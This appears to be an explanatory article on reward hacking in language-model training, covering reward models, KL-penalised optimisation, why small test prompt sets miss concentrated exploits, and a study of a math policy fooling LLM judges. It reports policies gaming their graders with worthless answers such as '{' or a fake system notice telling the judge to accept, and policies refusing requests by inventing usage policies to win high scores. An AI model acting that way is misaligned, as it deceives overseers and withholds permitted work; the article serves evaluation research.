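# Reward hacking that a small set of evaluation prompts misses and broader testing reveals

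## Learned rewards and how a policy exploits them

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's training score but does not serve, or even harms, what the score is meant to measure. It matters for language models because that score often comes from another trained model, which makes mistakes of its own. In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

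The trick emerged during training without anyone programming it. The evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, a model learned to predict their preferences, and training favoured whatever movements that model scored highly. Developers train chatbots in much the same way.

### From human choices to a score

People find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds, but they could not have judged everything the robots did, because such training can need thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts which clip a person would choose and can then score any amount of new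 behaviour by itself.

With a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change, and the user prefers the second. The reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

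P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the two answers score the same, the formula predicts an even split. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73 per cent chance of winning and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. Fitting adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The comparisons constrain the network only around the kinds of answer they contain, and it extrapolates to other kinds.

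### How training uses the score

The second stage changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it gives each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and answers below it less probable. For example, if four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average is 4, so the differences are −2, −1, −1 and +4. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the policy. It makes the same adjustment whether the 8 reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model.

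Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It takes the answers that the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form: the probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With β at 1, a two-point lead in score multiplies the odds in an answer's favour by about 7. With β at 0.5 it multiplies them by about 55. Two answers with equal scores keep their old odds, which is why Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this optimum as a filter on the starting model. An overrated answer still gains under the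 penalty, only less than it would without one.

In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams.

### Judges and rubrics do the same job

A learned reward is a score that comes from a trained model instead of a fixed rule. One kind is a reward model, and another is an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade another model's answers. The judge may choose between two answers, as a human rater would, or score an answer directly.

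*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a prompt, and the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. A rubric for a travel question might give three points for the correct visa rule and one for a clear layout. People can read and correct a rubric, which they cannot do with the inside of a reward model. But an LLM judge or a reward model usually still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and Shan and Shao point out that the rubric's wording and format can themselves shift the scores.

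A policy produces an answer and receives a score in much the same way whether the score comes from a human-preference model, an AI judge or even a programmatic checker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats all three as one kind of evaluator, which captures only part of what developers want.

### An error in the reward and an exploit in the policy

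The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is a better measure of quality that researchers use to check the proxy. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The term also covers behaviour that involves no learned reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting learned rewards from gaming software tests, tampering with the environment that runs them, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The survey warns against combining these into a single rate.

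A proxy reward contains an error if it gives the wrong score to some answer to a prompt, even if no policy ever writes that answer. The error leads to reward hacking only when a policy exploits it, which means the policy has learned to give a kind of answer that the reward overrates.

Whether a policy exploits an error in a learned reward depends on the starting model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy with a single prompt that an error on a sufficiently improbable answer has almost no effect on training. For this guarantee to hold, the answer's starting probability must be below a threshold that falls exponentially with the length of training. Some errors even help. If the reward underrates a mediocre answer that the policy already gives often, training is less likely to get stuck on it.

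A real policy also learns from many prompts at once, using the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues studied this in a very small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems, where they could compute the probability of every possible answer. Their reward was a fixed checker, not a learned one, and they rigged it to accept one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the share of wrong answers among the rewarded ones from about 13 per cent to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the final share averaged 16 per cent, ranging from 2 to 56 per cent across runs. At a higher learning rate, training amplified the shared error in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

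When an answer is rejected on one problem, training lowers its probability on that problem and, through the shared parameters, on others too. An exploit that earns reward on most prompts therefore tends to spread, while penalties on the remaining prompts hold back an exploit that earns reward on only a few. The strength of this effect depends on how strongly the prompts are coupled inside the model. The same equations imply that if the policy handles two kinds of prompt with largely separate mechanisms, penalties on one kind have little effect on the other, and an exploit can persist where it earns reward.

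### The gold-reward experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far training can go before the proxy stops being useful. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, instead. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without further human judgements, they could track both rewards throughout.

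They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both gave the same picture: the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

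- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = α/(2β), so a smaller β postpones the decline, and larger proxy models had smaller β. More comparison data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward attainable at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

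The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as optimisation proceeds. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing answers by proxy score would be less efficient, but the expected gold reward would still rise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

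Liu, Shi and Sun make the same point in statistical terms. A reward model may be accurate on average over human comparisons, but optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, which are disproportionately those the model overrates. The trained policy also produces answers that were rare or missing in the original data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a reward model, therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

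More recent work has found the same rise and fall beyond the original setting. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that updating the reward model with new feedback slows the decline, though each update helps less than the last. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with LLM judges, using the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning showed the same rise and fall. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high gold scores, but they had learned to fool both the training judge and the gold judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and then assessing their own refusal as appropriate.

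So a gold reward is a better measure than the proxy but still an imperfect one, and it can share the proxy's faults. The robot hand is an example of the same weakness in the human judgements a reward is learned from. Gao and colleagues mention it as an example of what their design leaves out, since they treat the gold labels as correct by definition.

### What the curve averages over

The smooth curve of 2022 is an average over many prompts. For one of them, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

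| Answers sampled | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls. The gold reward rises until the policy gives the right answer, a sponge, drops when it answers with a tornado, and then recovers. Even the gold model rates the final answer, a pothole, above the sponge. Someone who looked only at the first and last answers to this riddle would have concluded that more optimisation was safe. Gao and colleagues note that rewards on single questions do not follow the clean trend.

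The KL divergence hides local changes in a similar way. Gao and colleagues warn that a small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and Wang and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture the direction of a change. Suppose a policy goes from giving a certain bad answer 1% of the time to giving it almost always, but only on one prompt in a hundred. The divergence is about 4.6 on those prompts but less than 0.05 averaged over all prompts, so a developer watching the average would see almost no change. For comparison, best-of-n with n at 1,000 has a divergence of about 6. Testing the finished model on a few prompts also yields an average, over far fewer questions than Gao and colleagues used. How much the test misses depends on which prompts it leaves out and how the policy behaves on them.

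## Why a small prompt sample can miss an exploit

A learned reward can score answers correctly on almost every prompt and still overrate one kind of bad answer on a few. Training with a KL penalty can then make this exploit dominant on those few prompts, even as it becomes rarer than before on all the others. A developer who tries a handful of random prompts may well see only ones where the policy improved.

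### The best policy for each prompt

Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β again for the coefficient of the KL penalty. In symbols, the optimum of KL-penalised training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by Z(x), its sum over all possible answers to the prompt, turns it into probabilities. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers later largely rediscovered.

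*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Take a single prompt x and any candidate policy q. A little algebra shows that q's average reward on x, minus its penalty, equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q, π*)

The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if q equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum for that prompt. The objective for the whole prompt distribution is the average of these single-prompt objectives, and each can be optimized separately. An error in the reward on one prompt therefore changes the optimal answers to that prompt only. How often the prompt appears doesn't affect its optimal answers, so the optimal policy exploits an error on one prompt in a million as fully as it would the same error on every prompt.

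### A worked example

Suppose that 2 per cent of prompts are of a special kind, say requests for a reading list, and that the exploit is an invented reference that looks scholarly. The starting model gives the exploit 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, and β is 0.3. The reward gives a good answer 1 everywhere. It correctly gives the exploit 0 on ordinary prompts but mistakenly gives it 3 on special ones. The formula then assigns these weights:

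- On a special prompt, the exploit gets 0.01 × e^(3/0.3) ≈ 220 and a good answer gets 0.99 × e^(1/0.3) ≈ 27.8. The exploit's share is 220/247.8, or about 89 per cent.
- On an ordinary prompt, the exploit gets 0.01 × e^0 = 0.01 and a good answer again gets 27.8. The exploit's share is about 0.04 per cent.

The exploit's prevalence, its share of answers across all prompts, is 0.02 × 89% + 0.98 × 0.04%, or about 1.8 per cent.

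On ordinary prompts, training made the exploit about 28 times rarer, as the developer wanted. If true quality is 1 for a good answer and 0 for the exploit, average quality on these prompts rose from 0.99 to 0.9996. Across all prompts, average quality fell from 0.990 to 0.982, while the average proxy reward rose from 0.99 to 1.04. Almost four-fifths of that increase came from the special 2 per cent of prompts.

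A lower β lets the policy move further from the starting model:

| β | Exploit on special prompts | Exploit on ordinary prompts | Exploit on all prompts | Chance that 50 random prompts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 61% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.37% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.14% | 0.8% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 0.04% | 1.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | under 0.001% | 2.0% | 36% |

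At first the exploit becomes rarer overall, because the improvement on 98 per cent of prompts outweighs the damage on the rest. With β at 1, it is half as common overall, although it is already seven times as common on special prompts. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would conclude that mild training was removing the problem.

By the same formula, an exploit becomes as likely as all other answers together when its lead in score is about β times the logarithm of one over its starting probability. In this example, an exploit that starts at 1 per cent needs a lead of 1.4 points, and one that starts at one in a million needs about 4.1. With the example's two-point lead, the rarer exploit would reach a probability of only 0.08 per cent.

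### What shared parameters change

All this assumes that the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) states this assumption when it derives the same optimum for "a general non-parametric policy class". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise treats the formula as a convenient stand-in for flexible optimisation, not as a model of how a neural network trains.

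In a real policy, training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on others because they share parameters, as in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. An exploit can spread to prompts where it earns no reward, which makes it easier to find. If training on the special prompts in the example raised the exploit rate on ordinary ones to 3 per cent, overall prevalence would be 4.7 per cent and a test of 50 random prompts would miss the exploit only 9 per cent of the time. Shared parameters can also make an exploit harder to find. If penalties on ordinary prompts held the rate on special ones to 20 per cent, the harm would be smaller, but the same test would miss the exploit 80 per cent of the time.

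The model also has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it. At the start of the example, only one answer in 5,000 is an exploit on a special prompt. At that initial rate, a run that scores 100,000 answers would include about 20 exploits, and a very short run might include none. The formula describes the result that training moves toward, and a particular run may stop well before reaching it.

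### Why the reward model passes its own checks

A developer who checks the reward model earlier, on comparisons it has not seen, can still miss the error. Liu and colleagues explain that training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the comparison data may contain few of these answers.

In the worked example, the reward overrates the exploit by 3 points on special prompts and is right about everything else. It overrates the starting model's answers by an average of 0.0006 points. After training, the average is 0.053 points, about 89 times as much, although the reward has not changed. If the comparison data consists of pairs of answers from the starting model, only about one pair in 2,500 compares an exploit with a good answer on a special prompt. A reward model that misjudged only those pairs would be 99.96 per cent accurate. Wahi likewise argues that a class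 of mistakes can be too rare to affect an LLM judge's measured agreement with reference labels and still dominate the policy trained against that judge.

A limit on the average KL divergence doesn't rule out severe overrating on some prompts. Wahi derives a bound of M × √(d/2) on the growth in average overrating, where M is the range of the reward's errors in points and d is the policy's average KL divergence from the starting model. Here M is 3 and d is about 0.083, so the bound is 0.61 points, far above the actual growth of 0.053. But the bound covers only the average over all prompts. On the special prompts alone, overrating grew by 2.6 points.

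Liu and colleagues describe two ways to make the reward more robust. One is to average several reward models, so that no single model's errors decide the score. The other is to subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the reward estimate. A 2-point penalty on the exploit would erase its lead on special prompts and keep it at its starting 1 per cent, but only if the estimated uncertainty is high on exactly those answers. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes, and Wahi warns that even diverse models may all favour long answers or familiar phrases.

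### The chance of a clean test

Suppose a developer draws n random prompts, samples one answer to each and checks them all perfectly. If the exploit's prevalence is p, each answer is free of it with probability 1 − p. When the draws are independent, the chance that all n answers are free of it is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1.8 per cent, a test of 50 prompts misses the exploit about 40 per cent of the time, and a test of 500 misses it about once in 9,000. On average the developer would need 55 prompts to see the first case. Reducing the risk of a miss below η takes about ln(1/η)/p prompts, which is about 165 here for a 5 per cent risk. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this formula for rare triggers in general.

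In practice nobody knows p, and the developer has to reason backwards from the result. After a clean test, the highest prevalence still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

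By the rule of three, if a test of n prompts finds no exploit, the 95 per cent upper limit on the exploit's rate is about 3/n. For 50 prompts the limit is about 6 per cent, so the test can't rule out the 1.8 per cent rate in the example. For 500 prompts it is 0.6 per cent, which would be strong evidence against that rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still show no failures on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time, and getting that chance below 5 per cent would take almost 3,000 prompts.

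The calculation requires the number of trials and a definition of a trial, which published results often omit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its difficulty. A result of "0 per cent" therefore supports a different conclusion in each case. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

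A clean test should still shift a developer's beliefs somewhat. Suppose the developer thinks the policy is equally likely to be the one in the example or one that gives the exploit 0.04 per cent of the time on every kind of prompt. A clean test of 50 random prompts lowers the probability of the example policy from 50 to 29 per cent. A single clean answer to a special prompt lowers it from 50 to 10 per cent, shifting the odds as much as about 120 clean answers to random prompts would. Fifty special prompts would expose the example policy by producing about 44 exploits. Kaur likewise concludes that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models, and that choosing a more discriminating test usually takes less effort than enlarging a poor one.

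### Four ways to get a clean result

A test can miss an exploit because the prompts that trigger it are rare, because it is unlikely on every prompt, because the test set excludes the prompts that trigger it, or because the grader cannot recognise it. Drawing more random prompts fixes only the first two problems.

In the worked example, the triggers are rare. A random set of 50 prompts has a 36 per cent chance of containing no special prompt, which accounts for most of the misses. Each additional random prompt raises the chance of including one.

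A policy that gives the exploit 1.8 per cent of the time on every prompt would have the same prevalence. Its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the exploit, is low on all of them. With one answer per prompt, a test of 50 prompts misses this exploit exactly as often as the concentrated one. If the developer samples ten answers to each of the 50 prompts, the 500 answers almost always expose the evenly spread exploit but miss the concentrated one 30 per cent of the time. When the set has no special prompts, resampling can help only by turning up a rare exploit on an ordinary prompt.

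Survey statisticians have a correction for this. With m answers per prompt and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the concentrated case, ρ is 0.87, so 500 answers to 50 prompts carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. Kaur applies the correction to benchmarks built from templates and paraphrases, whose prompts may differ in wording but produce much the same behaviour. Even a correlation of 0.1 in groups of 25 reduces the effective sample size to 29 per cent of the nominal size.

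Sampling each prompt only once causes labelling errors. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from the open model Llama 3.1 8B under different random seeds and temperatures, and labelled each prompt by the majority. The label from a single answer differed from the majority label for about 7.5 per cent of prompts, and using three answers reduced this to 5 per cent. A majority vote shows how a model usually behaves, but it misses an exploit that appears in only two of 20 answers. To detect such exploits, a developer should count the prompts for which at least one answer contains the exploit.

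Even a very rare exploit can matter in a popular product. If an exploit appears in one answer in 10,000, a test of 500 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, yet a service that gives a million answers a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Testing more samples would eventually reveal it, but developers can also try to forecast its rate from the prompts in a small test that are most likely to elicit it.

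Adding more prompts doesn't help if the test set leaves out the kind that trigger the exploit. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains almost no snow, but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. If a test set contained special prompts at a rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, 500 prompts would miss the exploit of the worked example 54 per cent of the time. If it contained none, even a million prompts would only give a more precise measure of how much the policy had improved on ordinary ones. Kaur states the general result that, without some assumption connecting the test prompts to those that users send, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

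Benchmark prompts often bear little resemblance to what users ask. Kaur compared two similar benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18, while the average between benchmark prompts and real queries was less than 0.06. The benchmarks test deliberate attacks, which ordinary conversations rarely contain, so they may still resemble the prompts that attackers write. But a clean result on them gives no assurance about exploits that appear in response to ordinary requests, such as a request for a reading list.

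Adding prompts also does not help if the grader cannot recognise the exploit. If the grader catches a share s of the cases, the chance that a test of n prompts finds no exploit is (1 − sp)^n. A grader that catches one case in ten raises the number of random prompts needed in the example from 165 to about 1,650. The worst choice of grader is the learned reward that the policy was trained on. On the 50 special prompts, it would give the trained policy an average of 2.8, against 1.02 for the starting model, so the test most likely to expose the exploit would appear to show that training had greatly improved the model.

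Wahi describes a similar failure in a commercial system for finding defects, where an automated process rewrote the model's instructions and an LLM judge graded the results. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23 to 80 per cent. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The process changed the prompt rather than the model's parameters, but the judge still missed the exploit. Testing new prompts with the same judge can reveal that a system has memorised its test cases. Using a different judge on the same prompts can reveal that the system exploits the first judge's preferences. Kaur recommends running a test on a model already known to show the behaviour to measure how much the test can detect, but few developers publish that figure.

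### Reusing the same test

Every probability so far assumes that the test prompts had no influence on the policy. Developers often break this assumption without training on the test prompts. They save versions of the model (checkpoints) during training, run the same test on each, and release the one with the best result.

Suppose ten checkpoints are all as bad as the policy in the worked example, and a developer tests each on the same 50 random prompts. Luck alone makes some look better than others. The chance that at least one shows no exploit is 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single checkpoint. The developer would release the checkpoint that showed none. Its result no longer measures what a first test would have, because the developer chose the checkpoint for that result.

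*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a reused test set can become. The paper describes a simulation with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50 per cent on new cases. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label in the training data also held in a separate test set. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63 per cent on that same test set. Each check seemed reasonable, but together they fitted the classifier to chance patterns in the test data.

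Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models on image and language tasks and compared choosing training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set inflated the scores on every task. But in 20 of the 24 comparisons they report in detail, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. They also cite studies that built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by up to 15 per cent on the new sets, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because researchers had reused the old tests for years.

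Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that a strategy short enough to fit into a few tokens has little room for the quirks of a particular test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including training a reward model, and then compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent given only this prompt and the training data largely reproduced the result. Overfitting did occur when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on data the agents had never used.

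Detailed feedback adds to the risk. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), simulated attackers repeatedly submitted random combinations of two language models to four public benchmarks and used the feedback to build a final entry. When a benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the attackers won on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 49 per cent of trials. When it revealed the per-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95 per cent. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development resembles such an attack, but developers who track dozens of behaviours with a few prompts each receive the more detailed kind of feedback.

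These reassuring results concern average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of test cases. The verdict on a rare exploit may depend on one or two prompts, so luck can have much more influence on which checkpoint is chosen. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much each check reveals. It compares a model's results on the training and test data and, if they roughly agree, returns only the training result. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. Wahi recommends a simpler remedy for any test that has become part of development, which is to finish with a set of prompts that nobody has used before. For the checkpoint chosen from the ten, 50 fresh random prompts bring the chance of a clean result back down to 40 per cent, and 50 fresh special prompts bring it almost to zero.

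## A mathematics model that fools its judge only on hard problems

In the worked example, the reward overrated the exploit only on special prompts. But an exploit can concentrate on one kind of prompt even when the reward makes the same mistake on all kinds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges they used wrongly accepted worthless answers about equally often on easy and hard problems, but the model learned to exploit this mistake only when it trained on hard ones.

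### Judges that accept a bracket as an answer

The same correct answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5π and 90°, and a simple rule may reject one of them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14 per cent of correct mathematical answers. Some developers therefore give an LLM judge the reference answer and ask it whether the policy's answer matches.

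Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", yet the judge kept accepting them. In a later test on general questions, that judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 29 per cent of the time.

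Huang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in mathematics. Fine-tuning had made their 1.5-billion-parameter judge more accurate at recognising correct answers. After about 450 iterations of training against this judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy began to answer with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. Its training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of it fell steeply. Training against the original, less accurate judge caused no such collapse, although in a separate test that judge accepted empty symbols such as "{" on 24 per cent of problems. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit it.

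Lyu and colleagues tested a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy sometimes gives it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so predicting whether this will happen requires knowing how often each occurs.

### The 36 training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues had it make eight attempts at each of 21,845 problems with whole-number answers. Problems it solved once or twice formed a hard pool, where its average accuracy was 16.6 per cent. Problems it solved five to seven times formed an easy pool, where its average accuracy was 76.1 per cent. Each pool had 2,229 training and 100 test problems.

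The researchers took 14 patterns of worthless answer from the two earlier studies. Besides "{" and "Thought process:", these include random characters, the single word "True", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice with an instruction to accept the answer. For each pattern, they measured each judge's false-positive rate, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted the pattern as a correct answer. On 90 per cent of problems, the judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted a claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer. Another judge, xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems.

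On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems. The researchers therefore seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of those answers with patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that every pattern had each share once.

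Each run then consisted of 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. At every step, the policy gave eight answers to each of 32 problems. A rule-based checker that did not affect the reward compared the policy's final answers with the correct ones. It agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct answers in unusual formats that it failed to recognize.

Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues tested the policy twice on each of the 100 test problems from its own pool. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, both pools and three starting policies. Nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded patterns.

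### Exposure and the first exploit

Exposure is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, times how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying it by the 256 answers in a step gives the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step. For example, if a policy gives a pattern in 2.13 per cent of its answers and the judge accepts it 61 per cent of the time, the exposure is

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step

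The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and in 5 it did not rank highest on either factor alone. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became an exploit in these runs.

Exposure also predicted how many steps it took for a pattern to meet the test for exploitation. Doubling the exposure roughly halved that number. Patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they met the test. Measuring exposure requires far fewer answers than a training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers per pool from each starting policy. By the rule of three, a pattern that never appears among 4,000 answers has a rate below 0.075 per cent, so its exposure is below about 0.19 even if the judge always accepts it.

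False-positive rates predicted whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all almost as well as exposure did. Given an exploited and an unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97 per cent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 per cent of the time. For the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, the figure was only 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy is a single number for each judge, so it could not distinguish between patterns in the same run, and it also failed to rank the judges correctly.

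In the study by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9 per cent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the original judge was 93.3 per cent accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems, against 13 per cent for the original. Training the same three starting policies on hard problems produced an exploit in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original. Almost none of the ordinary answers are lone brackets, so a judge's accuracy on them does not reflect how it treats such patterns.

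### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the policy trained on easy or hard problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4, well above the level that was enough for patterns to spread on hard ones. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7 per cent of the patterned answers in both pools, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

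The cause is that GRPO takes the difference between an answer's reward and the group's average and divides it by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the answer's group-normalised advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

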